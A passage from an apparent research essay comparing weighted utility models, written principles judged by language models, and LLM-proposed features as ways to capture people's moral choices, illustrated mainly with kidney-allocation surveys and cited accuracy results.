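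A language model can fill the gaps in a list of principles with its own preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which developers replaced a detailed constitution with roughly one instruction, to do what is "good for humanity". That instruction is so vague that it leaves almost every decision to the model. The resulting model was still fairly well aligned, and it detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback.

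In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how ten language models combine moral considerations when nobody gives them a rule. The models first compared people described by a single act, and these comparisons gave each act a score on the Elo scale, a form of the Bradley-Terry model. They then compared people described by two acts. The sum of the two acts' scores explained 73 per cent of the variation in how the models rated these people.

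However, the models did not simply add up the scores. All ten gave higher average ratings to people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong than to people with two minor virtues, although the summed scores were nearly equal. The average lead was 35 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons. On five such pairs, 25 human participants were divided, while all ten models favoured the same person in each pair. Judging character is a different task from applying a list of principles, but a model with this tendency could give one firm answer in cases that divide the people it is supposed to represent.

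### Writing exceptions into the principles

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles so that they left less for the executor to decide. Their refined method tests each candidate principle early on a small sample and discards it if it rarely applies or is often wrong. If a principle is only moderately accurate, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of its successes and failures. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. For example, one favours the most correct and complete information, "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

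An exception of this kind plays the same role as an interaction term in a utility model. With the refined principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 78 per cent of pairs, and their accuracy was almost the same. The rise from 73 per cent is encouraging but uncertain, since each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Refinement did little to make different models interpret a principle the same way. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they voted for the same text 72 per cent of the time before refinement and 73 per cent after. Much of this disagreement involved the smaller models. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78 to 80 per cent of votes even before refinement, about as often as a model agreed with itself. Using stronger models as annotators may therefore reduce the disagreement, but it would not supply a missing rule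 for resolving conflicts.

### Putting the weights back

The trained decision trees in Clifford and colleagues' comparison learn a rule for combining the principles' votes from people's choices. They treat each principle's vote as a feature with three possible values, which makes the list of principles a fitted choice model again. The only new part is that a language model wrote the features and coded the cases. The majority vote is also a utility model, in which every principle has the same weight.

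The trees did not reliably beat this equal weighting. The single tree was less accurate, while the collection of small trees was 0.6 points more accurate with the original principles and equally accurate with the refined ones. Clifford and colleagues prove that a single tree would need at least 16,384 end points to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles exactly, but the training sets had no more than 800 pairs. Logistic regression would need only one weight per principle, but Clifford and colleagues did not include it. Findeis and colleagues call weighting principles by regression a promising extension of their method. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) had already used a language model to score texts on named features and logistic regression to weight the scores.

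In the kidney example, we can code a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1. Suppose that 90 per cent of people choose the patient favoured by both principles, and that when the principles conflict, 70 per cent go by years of life. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.85. The first is the sum of the two weights and the second is their difference, so years of life has a weight of 1.52 and waiting has a weight of 0.67. With these weights, the votes no longer tie. The score difference is 0.85 in favour of A, and the model predicts that 70 per cent of people will choose A.

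These weights still ignore how much is at stake, because a vote records only a direction. Suppose people's choices really depend on the amounts, with a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.3 for each year of waiting:

| A's extra years of life | B's extra years of waiting | Majority vote | Choose A, weights on votes | Choose A, weights on amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | Tie | 70% | 60% |
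| 1 | 5 | Tie | 70% | 20% |

The model with weights on votes picks the wrong patient in the second case. It can't distinguish the two cases because the principles cast the same votes in both.

Yet a sentence can express a rule that no set of scores can. The person who chose the patient with more years of life to gain, unless the other had waited at least three years longer, had circular preferences that a utility model can't reproduce. An executor that applied that sentence literally would get all of this person's choices right. *Inverse Constitutional AI* might have trouble finding the sentence, because it proposes principles from one pair at a time and no single pair reveals both the rule and its exception. Clifford and colleagues' refinement is more likely to find it, because it gives the discoverer the cases where a simpler principle failed.

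## Interpretability and generalization compared

Written principles seem easier to interpret than weights because anyone can read them, and they seem to generalize better because they can apply to cases that no researcher foresaw. How real these advantages are depends on what we mean by interpretability and generalization.

A model can be interpretable in three senses:

- A person can read it and say what it favours.
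- A person can work out its verdict on a case by hand.
- It reaches its verdicts in the same way as the people whose choices it describes.

### Reading the model

Suppose again that a model of choices between kidney patients has a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.3 for each year of waiting. If the patients in the survey differ by up to 20 years of life gained and by at most 5 years of waiting, life gained can change the score by up to 2.0 and waiting by only 1.5, even though waiting has the larger weight. The size of the weights also depends on the units and on how noisily people answered, so the weights, though exact, can mislead a reader who sees nothing else.

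The effects of coding can be harder to spot. In their repeated kidney study, Keswani and colleagues numbered the obesity levels from 0 for underweight to 4 for morbidly obese, with normal weight at 1. A linear model that uses these numbers directly and gives them a negative weight will favour an underweight patient over one of normal weight, even if no participant would. A reader who saw only the weight would have no reason to suspect this.

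Readers can understand "Prefer the patient who has waited longer" without a key to units or codes. But it is easier to read partly because it leaves out information, such as how many years of life would make up for a year of waiting.

### Working out the verdict

In the earlier choice between patient A, who would gain ten more years of life, and patient B, who has waited two years longer, the weights give A a lead of 10 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the model predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose A. Anyone can reproduce this calculation by hand. Larger models take more work, and nobody would calculate by hand with the thousands of parameters in the neural network that Agrawal and colleagues trained.

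A majority count of two principles, one favouring more years of life and the other a longer wait, is just as easy but ends in a tie. A language-model judge would break the tie, but we could find out which way only by running it. Clifford and colleagues also found that a judge often disagrees with a majority count of the same principles.

A judge's verdict can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the patients, such as the order in which they are described. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose between kidney patients without giving them any principles. Reversing the order changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in five of fourteen pairs, GPT-4o's in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. A weighted sum gives the same verdict in either order. A clear list of principles might make a judge steadier, though the study did not test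 this.

### Matching how the person decided

A model can be easy to read and compute but still misdescribe the person. For example, someone may care only about whether a patient has any dependants, while logistic regression gives every additional dependant the same weight. Cousins and colleagues point out that a neural network might learn such a threshold, but nobody could find it among the parameters. A sentence can express the rule explicitly: "prefer a patient with dependants to one without".

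A sentence can sound like a person's reason without being their actual reason. A language model given the same choices as a logistic regression might write "prefer the patient with more dependants" when that was not why the person chose as they did. Logistic regression makes the same mistake, but the plain wording could make it more convincing.

Some people care about this kind of match for its own sake. Cousins and colleagues quote a participant in the kidney interviews who worried that AI systems don't think like humans: "what they might think should be ranked as priority, I may not". The match also matters for prediction, because a model that reproduces someone's answers for the wrong reasons may fail to predict their answers in cases unlike those in the survey.

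### Three kinds of new case

Researchers usually measure held-out accuracy on choices from the same survey that they used to fit the model, but an allocation algorithm will also be used for patients unlike those in the survey. These patients' characteristics may combine familiar values in a new way or include a value outside the range that the survey covered. Their cases may also involve a moral consideration that nobody listed.

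Suppose that no patient in the survey had waited more than ten years, and that the survey never mentioned whether a patient had donated a kidney. The table shows what each method does with three new versions of the choice between A and B:

| New case | Weighted sum | Two principles, majority count | Two principles, language-model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gains 7 more years, B has waited 3 longer | Answers: 45% choose A | Fails: a tie | Guesses the rate of exchange |
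| A gains 10 more years, B has waited 20 longer | Guesses: under 1% choose A | Fails: a tie | Guesses the rate of exchange |
| A gains 10 more years, B has waited 2 longer and once donated a kidney | Fails: 60% choose A, as if B had not donated | Fails: a tie, as if B had not donated | Guesses whether the donation counts |

The weights generalize best to new combinations of familiar values. They specify how much of one consideration offsets a given amount of another, and this applies to any such combination as long as the effects of the considerations are additive.

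In the second case, the model assumes that the twentieth year of waiting counts as much as the first. If people gave no weight to waiting beyond ten years, 12 per cent would choose A, and the survey answers fit both assumptions equally well. Principles can be safer here when they agree, because their verdict doesn't require an assumption about how much the extra years of waiting count. If B would also gain more years of life, for example, both principles would favour B.

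In the third case, B gave a kidney to his sister years ago, and his remaining kidney has now failed. Many people might think this gives him a special claim, and the American lung score does award points to past donors. The weighted sum leaves out the donation, and nothing in its output shows that anything is missing. The majority count leaves it out too. Only the judge can take the donation into account, because it reads the whole description. But if it chooses B for this reason, it is drawing on its training and not on the survey.

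A broader principle could connect the donation to people's choices. Keswani and colleagues described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes but not past donations. A language model could explain the choices in such a survey by "prefer the patient with fewer violent crimes" or by "prefer the patient who has treated other people better". If violent crime is the survey's only information about how patients have treated others, both principles give the same result for every pair in it, so neither the choices nor held-out accuracy can show which is right. Only the broader principle favours a former donor, but it might also favour a volunteer firefighter, whom the same people may not want to put first.

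Both methods can be extended to cover past donation once somebody notices that it is missing. For the weighted model, a researcher can ask people about former donors and add a weight. If 70 per cent chose B in the third case, the weight would be about 1.25, slightly more than that of four years of waiting. For the list of principles, adding a sentence such as "prefer a patient who has donated a kidney" is quicker and needs no new answers. But if the majority of principles decides, B would then win by two to one even if A would gain thirty more years of life. With the new weight, the model predicts that 76 per cent of people would choose A in that case.

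### How language models fill the gaps

The results of Dickerson and colleagues suggest how a judge might guess when its principles don't settle a case. When two patients differed in only one feature, the models mostly chose the same patient as the majority of people if that feature was age or drinking, but not if it was the number of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependants. Order may partly explain this, because that patient came first in all three pairs of this kind, and the model's choice changed with the order only in pairs where the numbers of dependants differed.

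The models also combined features differently from people. Dickerson and colleagues gave them the eight types of patient from Freedman and colleagues' survey. People had traded age off against drinking and health. In contrast, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers in the conversation, and age first when they could not.

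The models' answers were firmer than people's. In the fourteen pairs, 17 per cent of people's answers favoured the less popular patient. When the researchers gave each model the same pairs sixty times, it departed from its usual answer between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the 17 per cent includes disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within one person. But the models also seldom chose to flip a coin when they could, whereas people did so in many of the pairs. A judge would therefore probably give a firm answer about the former donor even if people found the case hard.

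These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. This is a problem for a rule that depends on a model as judge, because replacing the model could change the verdicts even if the principles stayed the same.

### How many choices each method needs

Simple models have an advantage when there are few choices to learn from. In the Moral Machine data, the neural network overtook the utility models of Agrawal and colleagues only on large samples. One likely reason is that the network has to learn things that the utility model assumes. For example, the utility model gives a girl the same value in either group, while the network has separate inputs for the two groups and has to learn from the data that the values match.

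Pooling many people's choices doesn't necessarily make up for having few from each person. In the repeated kidney study, GPT-2 was trained on everyone's choices together but predicted individuals less well than small neural networks fitted to one person at a time. GPT-2's input described the patients but not the person choosing, so it had to make the same prediction for everyone who saw the same pair. It was also trained on only half of each person's answers, compared with 80 per cent for the individual networks, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

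Neither result directly tests extracted principles, because neither the Moral Machine network nor GPT-2 produced any. The network started with no information about the world. A language model that proposes principles already contains some information about why people might spare a child, which could let it learn from far fewer choices. GPT-2 also contained some of this information, but fine-tuning stored what it learned from the choices in its parameters rather than in sentences that people could read or another model could apply.

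Dickerson and colleagues came closer by asking language models to learn one person's priorities from examples. They used 40 choices from each of 132 people, between patients who differed in age, drinking and dependants. Eight language models read 20 of a person's choices and predicted the other 20:

| Method | Accuracy on the other 20 choices (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Language models, no examples | 54 to 64 |
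| Language models, 20 examples | 51 to 64 |
| Decision tree fitted to the 20 examples | 77 |
| Small neural network fitted to the 20 examples | 82 |

The examples contained enough information to predict the person's other choices, but the language models hardly used it. The fitted models had an easier task, since the researchers had already coded the three features that mattered. Unlike the fitted models, the language models also started with a bias about who should get a kidney, which could have kept them from learning from the examples.

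Training on choices helped more. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-14B, an open language model, on 3,960 choices pooled from the same people. Its accuracy on unseen choices rose from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as that of a decision tree or a small neural network trained on the same data. When people could also choose a coin flip, fine-tuning taught the models to choose it sometimes, but over 60 per cent of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient.

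The available evidence gives some reason to doubt that asking a language model to write principles first would help it use the examples. Sorensen and colleagues found that their written descriptions of people's values generally gave worse predictions than the example ratings behind them, at least for a model trained to use either. A description can't contain more information about a person than the examples it is based on, but it might still help a model that makes poor use of raw examples without that training.

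### The missing comparison

No study seems to have derived both weights and principles from the same moral choices and compared the two on new cases. Morlat and colleagues fitted weights to features described by a language model, but compared this method only with language models that answered directly. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, fitted weights to named considerations in everyday moral dilemmas, but compared those considerations with random and purely statistical dimensions instead of a list of principles.

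A direct comparison could ask several hundred people to judge about 150 pairs of kidney patients each, with ordinary written descriptions so that both methods start from the same text. Researchers would then give each method 10, 20, 50 or 100 of a person's answers and test it on the rest. They would need at least five competitors:

- a hierarchical Bayesian model with a fixed list of features
- extracted principles with a majority count
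- the same principles with a language-model judge
- the same judge with the person's choices but no principles
- the same judge with neither

If the judge did better with the principles than with the raw choices, writing the principles would have helped. If it did equally well without either, its success would come from prior knowledge about people in general.

The test pairs should include all three kinds of new case. For the third kind, some patients would be former donors, and neither the feature list nor the earlier pairs would mention donation. The fixed-feature model would not account for donation at first, so researchers should also measure how many new answers it needs before an added weight predicts people's choices as well as the judge's guess does. People should answer some test pairs again on another day, because their own inconsistency limits how well a model can be expected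 to predict their choices.

The same experiment could test interpretability. One group of readers would receive the weights and another the principles, and both would try to predict the model's verdicts on new pairs. To check whether a model matches how somebody decides, researchers would add pairs for which rival explanations predict different choices, such as two patients who are alike except that one has one dependant and the other has two.

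Part of this could start with existing data. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, 132 participants completed all five sessions, judging about 300 pairs each. At the end, the researchers invited them to describe their strategies. The researchers compared the features people mentioned with those that mattered in the fitted models, but did not test whether the descriptions could predict the choices. Somebody could give each description to a language-model judge and compare its predictions with those from that person's fitted weights. This would test only new combinations of familiar values, because the survey never mentioned donation and drew its patients' feature values from fixed ranges.

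## Letting a language model propose the features

Some researchers use a language model to name the considerations in ordinary language or to score each case on them, then use a statistical model to learn the weights from people's choices. For example, if some kidney patients were former donors, the language model would read the patients' descriptions, propose "has donated a kidney" as a feature, and code former donors as 1 and everybody else as 0. Logistic regression would then estimate the feature's weight from people's answers. Researchers also use this design to study preferences between chatbot answers. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), "includes educational content" had the largest weight in one dataset.

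### Naming features and scoring cases

In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) tested the two jobs separately. They used 148 scenarios in which somebody may be breaking a rule against jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property or cannonballing into a pool. In one, a stranger pays a man to break all his neighbour's windows. People had already judged whether each act was acceptable.

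GPT-4 read all the scenarios about one rule and listed the most important information for judging them. It then rated each scenario on each item in a separate conversation, and a linear regression predicted people's judgements from the ratings. Kwon and colleagues compared this with versions that used features from earlier psychological research:

| Who named the features | Who rated the scenarios | Accuracy (%) |
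| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 83.3 |
| Researchers | GPT-4 | 84.1 |
| Researchers | People | 88.1 |
| Nobody: GPT-4 judged directly | | 84.3 |

Replacing the researchers' features with GPT-4's lowered performance by about one scenario, while replacing people's ratings with GPT-4's lowered it by five or six. But the features were easy to name in this test. Researchers had written the scenarios by varying certain facts, such as the size of the stranger's offer, and these stood out because GPT-4 saw all the scenarios together.

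GPT-4 was just as accurate when it judged directly. The models with features better predicted how many people would accept an act, with an average error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 29 for GPT-4. This comparison favours the models with features because the researchers fitted the regressions to people's judgements and do not mention holding back any scenarios for testing.

GPT-4's ratings were sometimes too accurate to stand in for people's own estimates. It estimated the cost of repairing damage well, whereas people often overestimated it. If people always doubled the true cost, the regression could compensate by giving each true dollar twice the weight, but a single weight can't correct errors that vary from case to case. In a second experiment, about a powerful fishing hook that would ruin the fishery if too many people used it, people's estimates of the outcome worsened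 as the number of users approached the harmful level, but GPT-4's did not. A model of these judgements had an average error of 6 points with people's estimates and 13 with GPT-4's. To predict choices, researchers therefore need to know what people believe the facts are, although an allocation rule should presumably use the true facts.

### From reasons to ten dimensions

Wojtowicz and colleagues gave both jobs to a language model and used people's choices only for the weights. Their method has five steps:

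1. Sample. The researchers drew 100 pairs of actions from a published collection of everyday dilemmas, mixing similar pairs with very different ones.
2. Give reasons. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, wrote five reasons that people might have for choosing each action, or about 1,000 reasons in all.
3. Condense. The model merged the reasons into about 50 themes and the themes into named dimensions, each with a low and a high end. The researchers kept the ten on which the actions varied most.
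4. Score. For each dimension, the model judged which of two actions had more of the quality, with about 30 judgements per action. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped answers that changed with the order. A Bradley-Terry model turned the rest into scores.
5. Extend. A regression learned to predict the scores from each action's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its text.

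The ten dimensions were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure. Privacy, for example, ranged from sharing personal matters publicly (low) to keeping them private (high).

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". With only 20 choices per person, a model that used 4,096 numbers per action could fit anybody's choices in countless ways, while a model that used ten dimensions could fit them in far fewer.

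One group of 153 people only made choices. For each person, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of the 20 choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every choice. Accuracy was 8.1 percentage points higher with the named dimensions than with ten random directions through the same 4,096 numbers. The named dimensions also predicted better than the ten directions along which the texts varied most, so they seem to capture something that matters to people and not just differences in wording.

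Random directions are a weak baseline, however. In a simulation of the experiment with artificial participants, they predicted 52 to 54 per cent of choices, hardly better than chance, while the named dimensions predicted 56 to 59 per cent.

### Letting people correct the inferences

The other participants saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could affirm or remove each inference, and another could change each one to any of five levels, from "downplay" to "prioritize".

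The corrections work like partial pooling, except that the model pulls a person's weights towards what that person has said instead of towards a group mean. It looks for the weights θ that minimize

−log likelihood + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ contains the weights that the corrections imply, λ sets how strongly every weight is pulled towards zero, and μ sets how much the corrections count. Suppose someone's choices alone give privacy a weight of 2.0, with a standard error of 1.0, but she removes every inference about privacy, so her corrections imply a weight of 0. If λ is negligible, her new weight is about 2.0/(1 + μ), which is 1.0 when μ is 1 and 0.67 when μ is 2.

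The researchers ran a parallel study in which 449 people chose between films. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points, with the settings that worked best for other participants and with those that the website used during the study:

| Group and comparison | Dilemmas, best settings | Dilemmas, website | Films, best settings | Films, website |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices only: named against random dimensions | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
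| Affirm or remove: with against without corrections | 4.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Choose a level: with against without corrections | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Each row comes from a different group, so we can't add the gains together. For dilemmas, the best settings usually gave the corrections less weight than the website did. Corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to work from.

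Some of the gain may be circular. Each inference starts from the choice a person has just made, and the paper doesn't say whether the model used the corrections from a dilemma to predict the choice in that same dilemma. The effect is probably not large, since affirming and removing inferences brought no gain for films.

In the film study, people who affirmed or removed inferences still preferred the corrected summary of their tastes, by about one point on a six-point scale, and rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate. They may have liked the summary because it included their own edits, or because it described the tastes they wanted to have. If a hospital asked patients to approve a summary of their values, their approval would show that they accepted it as a statement of their priorities. The hospital would have to test the summary on new cases, as Lee and colleagues did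 with the food-donation models, to find out whether it predicted the patients' judgements.

### Finding features from people's verdicts

Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to name the dimensions without data on human choices. In COMETH, the method of Morlat and colleagues, people's judgements help determine the features as well as the weights. Morlat and colleagues used 50 scenarios for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support somebody and lying for self-interest. About 17 people judged each scenario.

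For each action, an algorithm groups scenarios by how people divided between blame, neutrality and support. It takes one scenario at a time and compares its distribution of responses with the average distribution in each existing group, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the scenario joins the closest group. Otherwise it starts a new one. The algorithm also merges groups that become nearly identical. This produced four to six groups per action.

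A language model then reads the groups and names five features of each in non-moral terms, such as "late at night". It codes every scenario as having or lacking each feature. A fitted model learns how strongly each feature indicates which group a scenario belongs to, and predicts that group's most common verdict. Accuracy was much lower without the learned weights, averaging between 17 and 40 per cent depending on the language model and prompt.

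The groups may be partly due to chance. Morlat and colleagues set the threshold using artificial samples of 1,000 judgements. With 17 judges, about one scenario in eight would fall beyond the threshold by chance, even if its true division of opinion matched the group's.

COMETH was about twice as accurate as language models that judged directly, but that ratio exaggerates its advantage. The figure for direct judgement appears to count invalid replies as wrong, and Llama 8B gave invalid replies to between 20 and 55 per cent of scenarios, depending on the prompt. Qwen 80B, which always gave a valid answer, matched the majority in about 45 per cent of scenarios when it judged directly and 59 per cent as part of COMETH.

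Morlat and colleagues also tried features that they had assigned by hand when writing the scenarios. The table compares these with the features Qwen 80B extracted, averaged over three prompts:

| Action | Accuracy with Qwen's features (%) | Accuracy with hand-made features (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euthanasia | 67 | 90 |
| Illegal protest | 54 | 94 |
| Stealing | 79 | 74 |
| Killing to protect | 91 | 44 |
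| Lying to support | 35 | 32 |
| Lying for self-interest | 31 | 20 |
| Average | 59 | 59 |

The averages are the same, but each list did much better than the other on some actions, so a combined list might beat both. The comparison may slightly favour Qwen's list, because Qwen had seen all the scenarios, including those later used for testing, when it proposed the features.

A language model that codes the cases can also add facts that nobody stated. For the farmer who shoots a stranger, the model marked "armed attacker" as present, although the only weapon the scenario mentions is the farmer's.

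### Spotting what matters among irrelevant details

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models identify morally relevant features. Six models and a group of lay people read short descriptions of moral problems, listed the relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance and explained their reasons. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model ranked the respondents.

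On twelve published vignettes, four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying features. GPT-4o had the largest lead, 0.33, which means it won about 58 per cent of comparisons. The researchers then wrote twelve new vignettes with irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. On these, no model beat the lay people, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from a lead of 0.14 to a deficit of 0.35, which means it won about 41 per cent of comparisons.

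The models may have done better on the published vignettes because those vignettes were in their training data, or because they contained little besides the relevant facts. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate these explanations. The new vignettes also went to a different panel of judges, most of them British. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each vignette but used each model's first answer, which made the human standard harder to beat. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, so the judges may not have been rewarding expertise. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better.

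The result still matters for the other studies in this section, whose cases were mostly short and tidy. Some of the published vignettes came from the collection that Wojtowicz and colleagues used. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all of them used cases that already highlighted the relevant features, and only one made models find those features in raw information. A hospital's notes on a kidney patient would be closer to raw information.

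### Whether the features are still imposed

A language model can propose many more candidate features than a committee would, which makes overlooking an important one less likely. But people still choose the model, write the prompt and decide which candidates to keep, and these choices partly determine the moral conclusion in advance.

None of the ten dimensions for everyday dilemmas is about harm to others or fairness. The prompt told the model to look for qualities "that different people value differently". Almost everybody counts harm against an action, so the model may have left it out for that reason, even though harm decides many cases. The researchers then kept the dimensions on which the actions varied most, which need not be the most important ones. The list includes moral integrity, but a large weight on integrity explains little when the question is which action is more ethical.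 If private actions in the collection also tend to be less harmful, part of people's concern about harm will appear as a weight on privacy.

One way to check a proposed list is to compare it with what people say when asked openly. Kwon and colleagues found considerable but incomplete overlap between GPT-4's features and those of psychologists, while Wojtowicz and colleagues did not check their dimensions against an outside list. For kidney allocation, the open survey by Freedman and colleagues would be a useful test. Researchers could see whether a model's list includes dependants, which people named unprompted, and life expectancy, a category that Freedman and colleagues had dropped.

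Researchers can also get features from language models indirectly. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare many pairs of items and give reasons, and a statistical model combines the reasons into features. This recovered features significantly better than asking a model for them directly, even GPT-5.4 with a high level of reasoning. Repeating this with several models would show which features depend on the choice of model. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models learn from much of the same text.

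Researchers can also test whether a feature's name fits its scores. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this for features of chatbot answers. A second model is given up to 100 new pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the name. The researchers keep the feature only if these picks agree with the feature's scores more often than chance would explain. A name that passes this test may still describe something that ought not to count.

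People's own edits are the most direct check, but Wojtowicz and colleagues only let participants correct the model's inferences about the ten dimensions, not add other dimensions. If participants could write in a missing consideration, the language model could score all the earlier cases on it, and researchers could estimate its weight from the choices they already had. This would work for harm, which a reader can often infer from the description of an action, but not for a past kidney donation that the descriptions never mentioned.
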